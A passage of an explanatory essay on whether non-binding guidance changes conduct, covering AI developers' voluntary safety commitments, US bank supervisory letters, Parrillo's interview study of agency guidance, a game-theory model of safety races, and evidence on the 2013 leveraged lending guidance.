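# How far non-binding guidance changes what AI developers do about safety

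## What non-binding guidance is and what counts as an effect

Non-binding guidance, which lawyers also call soft law, is a stated expectation about conduct that no court or agency can enforce directly. Governments, international committees, standards bodies and trade associations issue it under names such as principles, codes, recommendations, frameworks and letters. Binding law, or hard law, is a statute, regulation or order whose breach carries a legal penalty. Bank regulators and the bodies that oversee listed companies have relied on guidance for decades. In artificial intelligence (AI), it became common only in the late 2010s, and the leading AI companies made their first major safety promises to governments in this form.

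Frontier AI developers are firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and reason across many subjects. Their products change within months, while a statute can take years to pass. An agency can issue guidance without waiting for a legislature, revise it when the technology changes, and offer it to firms in other countries. But a firm may ignore the guidance, or endorse it without changing what it does. Gary Marchant, in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, defines soft law in much the same terms and calls such measures inherently imperfect because nobody can directly enforce them.

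### Where guidance shades into law

The word "directly" matters because guidance carries no penalty of its own but is often connected to something that does. How close that connection is varies widely.

In banking, supervisors' warnings are closely backed by the power to enforce them. A bank supervisor is a government agency whose examiners check how well banks manage their risks. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, compares its examiners in *About Bank Supervision* to referees, who watch the game and give warnings but do not play. It says examiners read a bank's documents, interview its staff, test its processes and report their assessment in writing. If they find a weakness, they issue a confidential finding, which the bank must fix. If the bank does not fix it, the examiners may lower its supervisory rating, or the agency may begin an enforcement action.

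In a supervisory letter, a bank regulator tells banks what its examiners will look for, without making a rule. The Federal Reserve issued one such letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, with two other federal regulators in April 2026. It concerns the statistical models that banks use to produce financial estimates. The agencies wrote that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for departing from it. In a footnote to that sentence, they kept the power to act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. A bank may therefore disregard the letter but must still manage model risk soundly, and the letter is the best available description of what the agencies think that involves.

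The Federal Reserve tried to separate guidance from binding rules in a 2021 regulation, *Role of Supervisory Guidance*. Under it, examiners do not criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance, though they may still cite guidance as an example of sound conduct. The rule began with a 2018 petition, whose backers wanted to bind the agencies' future leaders to that position. One commenter also wanted a safe harbour that would protect banks from supervisory criticism if they followed the guidance. Two public-interest groups opposed the rule, and one of them warned that banks would feel freer to ignore guidance. Neither side's position makes much sense unless banks had been treating guidance almost as an order.

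Guidance can vary in strength even within one agency. The regulators left generative AI, which they considered too new and fast-moving, out of the April letter. Later that year, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a separate framework for banks' use of AI, worded mostly in terms of what a bank "could" or "may" do. Both documents concern banks that use AI, and neither places examiners in the companies that build it.

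Basel standards become legally binding on a country's banks only when that country adopts them. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (BCBS), a forum of central banks and bank supervisors, sets these standards for bank capital and supervision. In the BCBS's *Charter*, members acknowledge that the committee's decisions have no legal force, but commit to writing its standards into their own countries' rules by a set date and to undergoing reviews of whether they have done so.

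Under a comply-or-explain code, the law requires a company to explain any departure from the code but leaves the decision to depart to the company and its shareholders. The UK Corporate Governance Code, for instance, includes a provision that independent non-executive directors should make up at least half of a company's board, excluding the chair. A company may have fewer, but the UK's listing rules, which are binding, require it to disclose the departure and give its reasons.

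A voluntary commitment, a public promise that a company often makes at a government's request, is less closely tied to law. In 2023 several AI companies promised the White House that they would red-team their models, which means having people try to provoke dangerous behaviour before release. There was no penalty for breaking the promise. Consumer-protection law does forbid deceptive statements, so a company that advertised tests it never ran might face trouble for the deception, though not for skipping the tests.

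A developer's safety framework is a published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. These frameworks seem to be the least binding form of guidance because developers can rewrite their own, but California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Developers still choose most of the content, but the state can penalise them for breaking their own policies.

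Non-binding guidance can also become law over time. Marco Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* traces the transparency and accountability requirements of the European Union's AI Act, a binding regulation of 2024, to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group drew up in 2019. A study of guidance therefore has to specify a date as well as a document, since a firm that follows the 2019 guidelines in 2026 may be responding to the Act instead.

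### The main AI instruments

Four instruments recur in the literature on AI developers.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF 1.0) on 26 January 2023 for voluntary use by any organisation that designs, deploys or evaluates AI systems. The framework is non-binding, though litigants may cite it as evidence of reasonable care. NIST is revising it, partly because the White House instructed the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

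The White House voluntary commitments consist of eight promises on testing, security and public trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) records three rounds of signing: seven companies in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The signers meant to keep the promises until regulation covered the same issues. President Biden's executive order on AI has since been rescinded, but the commitments still stand. They carry no penalties, and nobody is assigned to monitor them. The July text covered less than the publicity suggested, because it applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market. Read literally, it did not require a company just behind the leaders to red-team its own releases. The September text instead compared new models with the signer's own most advanced model.

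At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including firms from France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates. The companies mainly promised to publish a safety framework. The commitments have no legal force of their own.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is the instrument with the clearest legal backing. Signing is voluntary, and most of the large Western developers signed, though Meta refused. The code elaborates duties in the AI Act that bind companies whether or not they sign. Signers can use the code to show that they meet those duties, while non-signers must show it some other way. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce them with fines. The prospect of fines is a legal backstop, meaning a credible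 threat that binding law or a penalty will follow if firms ignore the guidance.

These four joined many existing AI soft-law programmes. Researchers at Arizona State University found 634 published between 2001 and 2019, about 90 per cent of them in the last three years of that period. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant reported the results in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. Public bodies had created 36 per cent of the programmes. Only about 30 per cent of all the programmes publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation.

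Even that figure is generous. *Soft law 2.0*, another account of the same survey, lists staff training, internal procedures, committees and a dedicated budget as mechanisms alongside verification by outsiders, so a company that set up an ethics committee could count. Some 79 per cent of the programmes were recommendations, strategies or statements of principle, and only 16 of the 634 were certification schemes or similar voluntary programmes. The survey also closed before governments had obtained any of the frontier developers' promises described above. Because it covered only the programmes' texts, its data don't show whether anyone followed a programme, even one with an elaborate mechanism.

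### Four levels of effect

To say that guidance "worked" can mean at least four things, which call for different evidence.

| Level | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | The firm endorses the guidance | A signature or public statement |
| Conformity | The firm acts in line with it | Records of conduct, compared with the text |
| Changed conduct | The firm acts differently because of it | The same records, plus an estimate of what the firm would otherwise have done |
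| Reduced risk | The firm causes less danger as a result | A measure of harm or danger, plus the same kind of estimate |

A hypothetical developer, Northfield, has tested every model since 2021 for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, because its large customers insist on the tests. In 2023 a government asks AI companies to promise such testing before each release, and Northfield signs. This counts as full adoption, and as full conformity from the first day, since the company's records match the promise. It does not count as changed conduct, because Northfield would have run the same tests anyway, so the promise has not made its models safer.

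Now suppose that a rival, Southgate, had run no tests before it signed the same promise, and began testing because of it. Its conduct has changed, but whether risk has fallen depends on what Southgate does with the results. If it releases every model on schedule whatever the tests reveal, the promise has produced test records without reducing risk.

Some real companies have been in a position close to Northfield's. Wang and colleagues scored the signers of the White House commitments against public documents. They found that every company reported its models' capabilities, as promised, and note that market forces clearly reward this. Half of the sixteen signers satisfied the promise to watermark generated images and sound because they built no models that produce either. The July 2023 signers also scored higher than the September group, and the researchers hypothesize that the earlier signers'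 business practices already fitted the commitments better.

The levels do not form a strict sequence. A company can change its conduct without adopting the guidance, as when it refuses to sign but starts testing because its competitors' signatures have led customers to expect it. It can also change its conduct without conforming, as when it goes from no tests to a few but still falls short of what it promised. And a promise can have an effect even when conduct does not change over time. Suppose Northfield's customers stop caring about the tests in 2025 and a competitor is about to launch. The managers would like to drop the tests but keep them because of the public promise. A chart of Northfield's testing would be flat from 2021 onwards, even though from 2025 the tests continue only because of the promise.

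### The missing counterfactual

In all these cases, the effect of guidance is hard to measure because it is the difference, Y₁ − Y₀, between what a firm does with the guidance in place (Y₁) and what the same firm would have done without it (Y₀). For a firm that signed, researchers can get Y₁ from records, but nobody can observe Y₀, the counterfactual.

A comparison group is a way to estimate it. The researcher finds similar firms that the guidance does not cover and uses their behaviour over the same period as a stand-in. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of signers tested their models before a promise and 90 per cent afterwards. The rise of 30 percentage points looks impressive. Over the same years testing among non-signers went from 30 to 50 per cent, perhaps because the tests became cheaper. The estimate is then:

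(90 − 60) − (50 − 30) = 10 percentage points

Economists call this a difference-in-differences. It assumes that, without the guidance, both groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. This is a strong assumption for voluntary promises. A company that already plans to expand its testing gives up least by signing, so signers were probably already set to improve faster than non-signers, which inflates the estimate. If non-signers copy the signers, however, the gap narrows and the estimate understates the real effect.

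Migration, the movement of a risky activity from firms the guidance covers to firms it does not, distorts the comparison more. If signers stop some dangerous line of work and non-signers take up exactly as much of it, total danger does not change. Comparing the two groups would still show a benefit twice the size of the activity that moved, because it counts both the fall among signers and the rise among non-signers. Showing that changed conduct has reduced risk therefore requires looking at the whole industry.

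Banking is fairly well suited to studying the effects of guidance because there are many banks, examiners keep records on them, and guidance often comes with a size threshold. The Federal Reserve expects its April 2026 letter to matter mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so a future study could compare banks just above that threshold with banks just below it.

Frontier AI lacks a good comparison group for measuring the effect of a promise, because there are few developers and the most prominent American ones signed nearly everything. Nine of the sixteen White House signers also signed in Seoul, and the two sets of promises overlap. A company that began a new kind of test in late 2024 might have been responding to either set, to both, or to its customers. Firms that didn't sign a given promise tend to differ from the signers in size, country or line of business, so comparing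 the two groups is unreliable. Wang and colleagues recommend that signers publish regular reports, partly to clarify whether they have done anything they would not have done without the promise.

Without a comparison group, researchers have to rely on documents with known dates, interviews with the people who made the decisions, and cases where a firm kept a promise to its own disadvantage. A developer that delays a profitable release to finish a promised test provides better evidence of changed conduct than one that publishes a report it would have published anyway.

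## Why firms follow guidance they may ignore: models, interviews and experiments

Records of what a company did seldom show why, so some researchers have asked the people involved. *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), by the law professor Nicholas Parrillo, draws on interviews with 135 people who deal with guidance from US federal agencies. Parrillo was investigating an old dispute among American lawyers. To make a binding regulation, an agency must publish a proposal, take public comments and respond to them, which is slow and expensive. It can issue guidance without these steps because, in theory, nobody has to follow it. Critics say that firms often have no practical choice, so agencies can use guidance to make law without going through the required procedure.

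Parrillo concluded that firms are often under pressure to follow guidance, as critics claim. He attributes the pressure mainly to the laws that agencies administer and to the way firms and agencies work, rather than to officials trying to coerce them.

Parrillo held the interviews between September 2016 and July 2017, without a fixed list of questions. Most lasted 60 to 90 minutes. He began with well-connected people and asked each for the names of others who knew the subject. About half of the interviewees worked in industry, a quarter were serving officials, and most of the rest came from unions and advocacy groups. The interviewees' combined knowledge covered regulation of the environment, food and drugs, workplace safety, energy, agriculture, aviation, health care and banking.

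Many of the firms wanted guidance. Nicholas Parrillo guessed in his testimony to Congress (*Written Testimony of Nicholas R. Parrillo*, 2018) that most firms in most industries want it most of the time. Statutes often give an agency wide discretion, and without guidance a firm may learn how the agency will use that discretion only after investing in the wrong thing. One drug company executive accepted the case for formal regulations in the abstract, but preferred to know what the agency was thinking "rather than wait twenty years".

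### Four sources of pressure

The pressure to follow guidance can be overwhelming when a firm needs an agency's permission before it can act. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before anyone may sell it, and the maker has to pay for clinical studies before it learns whether the drug will be approved. FDA guidance describes how to design those studies, but a company may legally design them differently. A former official said that if a company asks in advance whether its own design is acceptable, the agency often replies that the company can go ahead and that the design "will be a review issue". The company then has to pay for the studies before it learns whether the FDA accepts the design. Another former official advised applicants to find out what the FDA wants, then "do it and don't argue".

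An agency's power to delay can matter as much as its power to refuse. Carmakers cannot sell a new model until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies its emissions, and a delay of a year or two is enough for a competitor to get ahead, so they do what the certifying office asks. A paper mill renewing its air permit under the same statute can argue harder, because its old permit remains valid while the application is pending. Pesticide makers care intensely about the EPA's guidance on safety studies until the agency registers their product. After that they can refuse its further requests, because registration is hard to revoke.

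Banks face a different pressure because examiners inspect them repeatedly. A former senior Federal Reserve official who later advised banks said that no bank can comply with every regulation all the time. Banks therefore want examiners to see their lapses as honest mistakes, and following guidance helps earn that trust. The official told clients never to answer an examiner with "it was only guidance". Another interviewee recalled an examiner who criticised a bank by citing an article the examiner had written for the Federal Reserve's magazine. The bank's advisers thought this was improper, but the bank did not want to fight with its examiner.

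Firms will only go so far to keep a regulator's goodwill. One interviewee, a policy researcher who had worked in consumer finance, estimated that a bank would not antagonise its regulator over guidance that threatened a line of business worth $10 million or $20 million, but might if the business were worth $100 million.

Several people thought that firms exaggerate the danger of losing an agency's goodwill. A former senior official said that the FDA reviewers who decide on drug approvals would not even know that a company was in an enforcement dispute with the agency. But Parrillo points out that a firm that expects retaliation will follow guidance whether or not the agency would retaliate.

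The staff who handle guidance at a firm are often not lawyers, and many care little whether a document is binding. American companies have hired many compliance officers since 1991, when new federal sentencing guidelines encouraged firms to set up compliance programmes. These officers write the firm's internal policies and deal with its regulators, so they have their own reasons to stay on good terms with an agency. One law firm partner said that compliance had come to mean "doing what the agency wants you to do", as distinct from obeying the law. The general counsel of a Fortune 500 company could not remember anyone asking her whether the company might decline to follow guidance.

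The evidence on compliance staff is thinner than the rest. Parrillo notes that their influence varies even between firms in one industry and that companies publish little about it. One interviewee had found in-house lawyers more cautious than the compliance staff.

Firms also fear enforcement. Ignoring guidance is not an offence, but the agency may decide that the firm has broken the statute or regulation that the guidance interprets. How much this matters depends on the chance of detection, the cost of a proceeding whatever its outcome, the chance of losing and the size of the sanction. An executive at a drug manufacturer said her company multiplies the probability of enforcement by the damage to the business and weighs the result against the benefits of departing from the guidance.

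All four quantities vary widely. Parrillo reviews studies of how share prices react when an agency accuses a listed company of wrongdoing. If the alleged victims are the company's own customers or investors, it often loses much more value than it will later pay in penalties and damages. In accounting fraud cases, it loses about seven times as much. If the victims are outsiders, as in most pollution cases, the loss is about the size of the payments, so bad publicity adds little. Sanctions also vary in severity. Health officials can exclude a hospital from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, and several excluded hospitals closed soon afterwards. Drug companies, by contrast, have paid settlements in the billions, but these were often a manageable share of their revenue from the product concerned.

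### Where firms can ignore guidance

If these pressures explain why firms follow guidance, firms should follow it less where the pressures are weak. Parrillo looked at several such areas, and the interviews were broadly consistent with that prediction.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates safety in most American workplaces. It approves nothing in advance and has so few inspectors that the average employer can expect a visit about once a century. Its fines are often only a few thousand dollars. A safety consultant who had spent 29 years at the agency said the average construction company or manufacturer follows its guidance "not at all". Another interviewee had also worked for the agency that regulates mine safety. Its inspectors visit each mine four times a year and the operators know them personally, so guidance is a normal part of the business in mining.

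Very large companies are an exception. A former deputy head of OSHA, whose later clients were almost all among the hundred biggest American firms, said the agency's guidance had a "pretty uniform and profound" influence on them. But others said the most sophisticated companies know more about safety than OSHA does and find its guidance frustrating. Expertise makes a firm better able to follow guidance but also more willing to question it.

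The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau regulates both large banks and non-bank firms such as payday lenders. According to a former senior official there, banks usually act on its guidance, while many non-bank lenders "hope the agency will never find them". Non-bank lenders don't need federal approval to merge or expand, many never see an examiner, and fewer of them than banks employ compliance staff.

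David Vladeck, who once ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, was pessimistic about using guidance to raise standards. His agency had to win its cases one at a time and tended to win only against firms that fell below an accepted industry norm, and guidance could not change that norm. He recalled one success, the 2009 guidance on product endorsements in social media, but it restored an old norm in a new medium. If he is right, guidance is better at bringing lagging firms up to the industry's usual practice than at getting leading firms to do something new.

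These contrasts are the most persuasive part of the study because some of them hold a good deal constant. The pesticide maker deals with the same agency before and after registration, and only its need for approval changes. The comparison between banks and payday lenders is weaker. They differ in approvals, examinations and staff, so we cannot tell from the interviews which difference matters most.

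### Why agencies rarely make exceptions

Guidance is supposed to leave room for exceptions, so a firm with a better way to meet the underlying law should be able to ask the agency to accept it. If the agency always refuses, the guidance works much like a regulation. Parrillo found that agencies often refuse, usually for reasons that have little to do with wanting to coerce firms.

Much of the demand for rigidity comes from industry. When an agency excuses one firm, its competitors complain that they are at a disadvantage, and they may stop cooperating. A former director of civil enforcement at the EPA used to tell companies that they might find its penalty policy arbitrary, but the agency at least applied it equally to everyone. Journalists, advocacy groups and members of Congress also see exceptions as favours, and each exception invites more requests. Career officials at Medicare felt that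 "saying 'no' to everybody is fair", and refusing everyone spared them meetings to hear hard-luck stories.

Flexibility also creates more work for firms and agencies. An airline that wants to depart from an aviation circular may have to repeat, for its own method, all the research and testing that the regulator did for the recommended one. The agency then has to check the airline's case. The Army Corps of Engineers decides about 45,000 times a year whether a piece of land falls under the Clean Water Act, and its field staff use a checklist because they could not otherwise handle that many decisions. A firm that is refused can appeal to a more senior official, but many fear offending the junior official, whom they will deal with again.

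Parrillo is most critical of agencies that refuse exceptions simply because they are convinced their guidance is right. He argues that such agencies should instead make a regulation through the full procedure.

Parrillo calls his remedy "principled flexibility". The agency grants exceptions, publishes its reasons for each, and applies each exception to all similar cases from then on. Competitors then get the same treatment, and having to give reasons limits the number of exceptions. But somebody has to investigate each request, and a senior official usually has to approve it. A firm may also hesitate to pay for the evidence to support its request if its rivals will benefit from the result. Because no agency has the resources to do this for every document, Parrillo would give priority to guidance that firms feel most pressure to follow, and to cases with little legitimate demand for consistency.

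The Administrative Conference of the United States (2017), the federal advisory body that commissioned the study, used it as the basis for a recommendation on how agencies should use guidance. The recommendation is itself non-binding.

### What interviews cannot show

Edward Rubin, who reviewed the study for Jotwell in 2022, accepted that in-depth interviews cannot establish how common a practice or belief is. He still found it convincing when several people with decades of experience called something widespread. Their agreement seems to be good evidence that the pressures exist, but weaker evidence of how large they are.

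The sample leans towards people who take guidance seriously. Of the 100 interviewees outside government, 58 had once worked in an agency, and many others advised companies professionally. A chain of referrals among experts was unlikely to reach the manager of a small firm that had never read a guidance document. Advisers also know more about what they recommend than about what their clients do. The former Federal Reserve official who told banks to follow guidance admitted not knowing whether they did.

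Of the four levels of effect, the interviews are good evidence of conformity, and they also show the motives behind it. They give some support to the claim that guidance changed conduct, since interviewees described decisions they would have made differently without it. They can't show how large the change was, and they contain almost nothing on whether risk fell. For banks, researchers can estimate the size of the effect using lending records and comparison groups.

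The findings also may not apply to promises that AI companies make to governments. Nearly all the guidance in the study explains how an agency will use powers it already has under a statute, and these promises may have no such statute behind them.

### A simple decision rule

Parrillo gives no formula, but a simple rule captures most of what his interviewees described. It is a simplification introduced here, not a result from his study. A firm follows guidance if

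c < v + p(k + q·s)

where c is the cost of following it and v is the value of the regulator's goodwill, including faster approvals. The chance that the regulator detects a departure and starts a proceeding is p, and k is what the proceeding costs the firm even if it wins. The chance of losing is q, and s is the cost of the sanction.

Consider a bank and a developer that regulators barely watch, with invented figures in millions of dollars.

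| | c | v | p | k | q | s | Gain from following: v + p(k + q·s) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 20 | 15 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.5 | 40 | 15 + 0.8 × (5 + 20) = 35 | Follows |
| Lightly watched developer | 20 | 2 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 + 0.1 × (5 + 0.2) ≈ 2.5 | Does not follow |

Following the guidance costs each firm 20. The bank gains 35 from doing so, while the developer would gain about 2.5.

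The threat of enforcement is worth 20 to the bank, which only equals the cost of following the guidance, so goodwill decides whether it complies. Goodwill raises the total to 35, and the bank would accept any guidance that costs less than that and reject guidance that costs 100. The interviewee who put the limit somewhere between $20 million and $100 million described much the same pattern, but the numbers in this example are invented and cannot confirm that estimate.

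Inspectors and penalties each make the other more effective, so a larger penalty alone has little effect on the developer. With detection at 10 per cent, the sanction would have to exceed 875 for following the guidance to be worthwhile. If detection rose to 80 per cent, as for the bank, a sanction of just over 87.5 would be enough. If detection were certain but the sanction stayed at its original 1, the gain would come only to 7.2.

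The rule has no separate term for compliance staff, although they may make a firm overestimate p or put a higher value on v. All the quantities are the firm's beliefs, which may be wrong. The cost c is net of any benefit the firm gets from the conduct itself. Northfield's customers already insisted on safety tests, so its c would be zero or less and it would need no pressure from a regulator. The rule also doesn't show how large v, p and s are for real frontier developers, which is an empirical question.

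### Promises in a race

The rule also leaves out the effect of other firms' decisions. In a race, a developer that stops to run tests may lose the market to one that does not. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues modelled this situation as a mathematical game, in which each player's payoff depends on the others' choices, in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021).

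In their game, two developers race to complete a product. The first to finish wins a prize, which the two split if they finish together. In the main calculations, the prize is 10,000 and the product takes 100 steps at normal speed. At each step, the developers also share market revenue of 4 in proportion to their speeds. A safe developer pays 1 per step and moves at normal speed. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves 1.5 times as fast, but runs a risk, r, of a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

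Suppose that r is 60 per cent. The model's formulas then give a developer these average payoffs per step:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer is unsafe | 61 | 31 |

The developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever the rival does. If both are unsafe, they get 31 each, but if both were safe, they would get 51 each. This result comes mainly from the speed a safe developer loses when the winner takes nearly everything. Safety's direct cost of 1 per step hardly matters here.

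This dilemma arises only when the risk, r, falls within a certain range. If an unsafe developer works g times as fast as a safe one, then, leaving aside the small sums, two unsafe developers finish g times as fast as two safe ones but keep, on average, only a fraction 1 − r of the prize. Two safe developers are better off than two unsafe ones when r > 1 − 1/g. But a developer who is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival does better by being safe only when r > 1 − 1/(3g). When g is 1.5, these thresholds are 33 per cent and about 78 per cent. Between them, both developers would be better off being safe, yet unsafe conduct spreads. Below 33 per cent, both gain from taking the risk, and Han and colleagues regard penalising it as over-regulation.

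The model's 100 developers tend to copy whoever is doing better and occasionally try something new, rather than calculating any of this. Han and colleagues work out how much of the time each strategy prevails.

In the next version of the model, developers can promise each other to be safe. A promise takes effect only if both agree to it, and a developer who refuses can act unsafely without being punished. Some developers promise and then cheat, some keep their promises but leave punishment to others, and some keep their promises and punish cheats by slowing them down, which also slows the punisher. Developers who are willing to promise will still race unsafely if their rival refuses.

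That last feature is why the promises work. With r at 60 per cent, two punishers who keep their promise earn about 51 each. A developer who refuses to promise earns 31, because it has no safe rival to exploit. A cheat starts off fast, but the punisher cuts its speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If punishing slows the punisher only slightly, from 1 to 0.7, it still outpaces the cheat. Keeping the promise therefore earns more than refusing or cheating, and it spreads. When the risk is low, honest refusers do best, and nobody punishes them.

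Han and colleagues compared voluntary promises of safe conduct with a system that punishes all unsafe conduct, whether or not developers had promised to avoid it. When punishment was effective and placed little burden on the punisher, that system suppressed risk-taking even in races where both developers would have gained from it. Letting developers make promises avoided this and also made them safer across much of the range where the dilemma arises. The results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing.

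Weak punishment undermines the scheme. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as it slows the cheat, some cheats survive. Halving the institution's penalty also made developers behave less safely within the dilemma range.

The model by Han and colleagues supports agreements that developers can choose whether to join, which is all that "voluntary" means in the paper's title. Once developers join, the agreement binds them, and every breach is detected and penalised. Han and colleagues suggest using legal contracts to achieve this. The White House commitments lack both the monitoring and the penalty.

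Two other assumptions matter at least as much for AI. First, a disaster in the model wipes out the unsafe developer's winnings but harms nobody else, so "social welfare" means the welfare of the developers. If the public also suffers, safety becomes the better choice at a risk below 33 per cent, and letting honest refusers take risks looks much less attractive. Second, developers learn by copying success, and the payoffs they compare already include the average loss from disasters. Real companies may see years of profitable risk-taking before the first disaster, and copy the risk-takers in the meantime.

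The promises are also always between two developers. Han and colleagues expect their findings to apply to larger groups but left promises among many developers for later work. When several frontier developers are racing each other, one refusal might make the others reconsider.

### Randomised tests

Han and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people cooperated more after making commitments. Randomised trials can also test guidance itself. Researchers choose at random who receives it, so the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance. The group that doesn't receive it provides an estimate of what the recipients would have done without the guidance.

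McNamara and colleagues (2018) tested whether a professional code of ethics changes decisions. They gave software engineering students and working developers a series of short workplace dilemmas involving ethics, and told some of them to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society for computing. The instruction had no observable effect on their choices. The decision rule would predict this result, because the participants faced no regulator whose goodwill they needed and no risk of detection or penalty. Only the code's persuasiveness could have influenced them.

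Sacarny and colleagues tested letters to doctors who prescribed unusually large amounts of certain drugs to Medicare patients. In the first trial, a letter comparing doctors with their peers had no detectable effect on their prescribing of controlled drugs such as opioids. In a later trial, doctors received several letters telling them that their prescribing of quetiapine, an antipsychotic, was high and under review. They prescribed less of it than the comparison group. Like the supervisory letters that banks receive, these letters made no new rule, but they raised the apparent chance of scrutiny, which may be why they worked. But the trials also differed in the drug and the number of letters, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the warning.

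All these trials tested individuals. Companies may respond differently because they have compliance staff, competitors and shareholders, and an employee who answers a questionnaire differently may have no say over when the company releases a model. No well-known trial of this kind has tested AI companies, and there are too few frontier developers for one to give a precise estimate. A government could send letters to a random selection of the many thousands of businesses that use AI models, but this would provide little evidence about the few companies that build the most capable ones.

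## Letters from US bank supervisors, studied with comparison groups

Bank regulators do not choose at random which banks receive their letters, so nobody can test those letters the way Sacarny and colleagues tested letters to doctors. But American banks report their lending every quarter, and some letters matter much more to some lenders than to others. Economists have used such differences to estimate what banks would have done without two pieces of guidance, one from 2013 on loans to heavily indebted companies and one from 2006 on loans for commercial property.

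### The leveraged lending guidance

A leveraged loan is a loan to a company that already has a lot of debt relative to its earnings, or will after borrowing. Private equity firms often use such loans to buy companies, which then have to repay them. One bank usually arranges the loan and shares it among a syndicate of lenders, which may include investment funds as well as banks. The arranging bank often sells much of its own share soon afterwards.

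On 21 March 2013, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, issued joint guidance on leveraged lending. The business was growing fast, unregulated investors were taking a larger part in it, and lenders were relaxing their standards. According to Liberty Street Economics' *Did the Supervisory Guidance on Leveraged Lending Work?* (2016), this reminded the agencies of the mortgage market before the financial crisis. The guidance set minimum expectations for how banks should assess borrowers, value companies, rate each loan's risk, manage loans they had not yet sold, and deal with loans that went bad.

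The agencies told each bank to write its own definition of a leveraged loan and listed some common features. *Prudential policies and their impact on credit in the United States* (Calem, Correa and Lee, 2017) summarises these features, such as the loan paying for a buyout or the borrower's total debt exceeding four times its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. A bank with a narrow definition could therefore leave out loans that a competitor would count.

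The guidance gave figures for a borrower's debt, but none for how much leveraged lending a bank could do before its examiners became concerned. The agencies warned that debt above six times earnings "raises concerns for most industries", in a passage quoted in a newsletter from the data vendor Cobalt Intelligence. They also suggested that a borrower should be able to repay about half its debt within five to seven years, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's memo *OCC and FDIC Rescind Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance*.

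On 7 November 2014, almost 20 months later, the agencies published answers to frequently asked questions about the guidance. They said it also covered the nonbank subsidiaries of banking groups, loans that a bank bought from other lenders, and loans that it made only to sell. The last point mattered because a bank that planned to sell a loan within weeks might have thought the loan's risk was not its concern. Calem and colleagues suspect that examiners had spent those months checking banks and finding weaknesses.

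### Comparing banks with other lenders

Leveraged lending peaked around the first quarter of 2013 and then declined. Lenders may have responded immediately to the March guidance, or companies may have wanted fewer loans. Total lending across the market does not show which explanation is right.

*Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared three groups of lenders. The first was the large banks that the Federal Reserve supervises most closely, through a special committee for institutions that could endanger the whole financial system. The second was other banks, which received the same guidance but faced less intensive supervision. The third was nonbank lenders, such as private equity firms, which the guidance did not cover.

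For each letter, the difference-in-differences method introduced earlier subtracts the change at other lenders from the change at closely supervised banks. A fall in demand that affects both groups equally cancels out. The result would still be misleading if the closely supervised banks had already been gradually leaving the business for other reasons. Having two letters helps check for this, because a steady exit should have shown up after the first letter as well as the second.

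Kim and colleagues found that the guidance mainly affected the large, closely supervised banks, and only after the agencies issued clarifications in November 2014.

A researcher who stopped the same comparison in mid-2014 might have concluded that the guidance had failed, while one who compared 2012 with 2015 might have credited the first letter with an effect that came only after the second letter.

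Kim and colleagues also found that leveraged lending migrated to nonbanks, so a comparison between banks and nonbanks exaggerates any fall in total lending.

Migration need not be harmful if the new lenders are careful, and Kim and colleagues did not find that nonbanks had laxer lending policies than banks. But nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund the additional lending. A bank that stopped lending to an indebted company might therefore be lending to a fund that lent to the company instead. The fund's investors would take the first losses, which would partly protect the bank, but the bank's examiners would find it harder to see what ultimately backed its loan. Kim and colleagues concluded that the guidance had reduced banks' leveraged lending, but were less sure that it had made the financial system safer.

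The effect on the market seems to have been brief. The credit-rating agency S&P judged that supervisors' scrutiny "likely contributed to the temporary slowing" of the market in 2015 and perhaps kept it from growing even larger later. Lenders' terms had weakened by the time S&P's *Six Key Risks In Leveraged Lending For Financial Institutions* (2018) appeared. The agency expected lenders to recover about 65 per cent after a default on new loans with first claim on a borrower's assets, down from 75 per cent before 2017.

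### A check from the supervisors' own records

Kim and colleagues' early work used a commercial database, while Calem and colleagues used a registry of large syndicated loans that supervisors maintain. For each quarter from late 2009 to autumn 2015, Calem and colleagues calculated the share of each lender's new syndicated term loans that went to borrowers rated below investment grade. They controlled for interest rates, market volatility and investors' appetite for risky bonds, which should reflect much of the change in demand.

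They also found no reduction after the first letter, and banks' risky share even rose in the quarter when it took effect. After the clarifications, the share fell by 15 to 26 percentage points, depending on how many quarters they counted. This was a large change, since banks' share averaged 71 per cent over the whole period.

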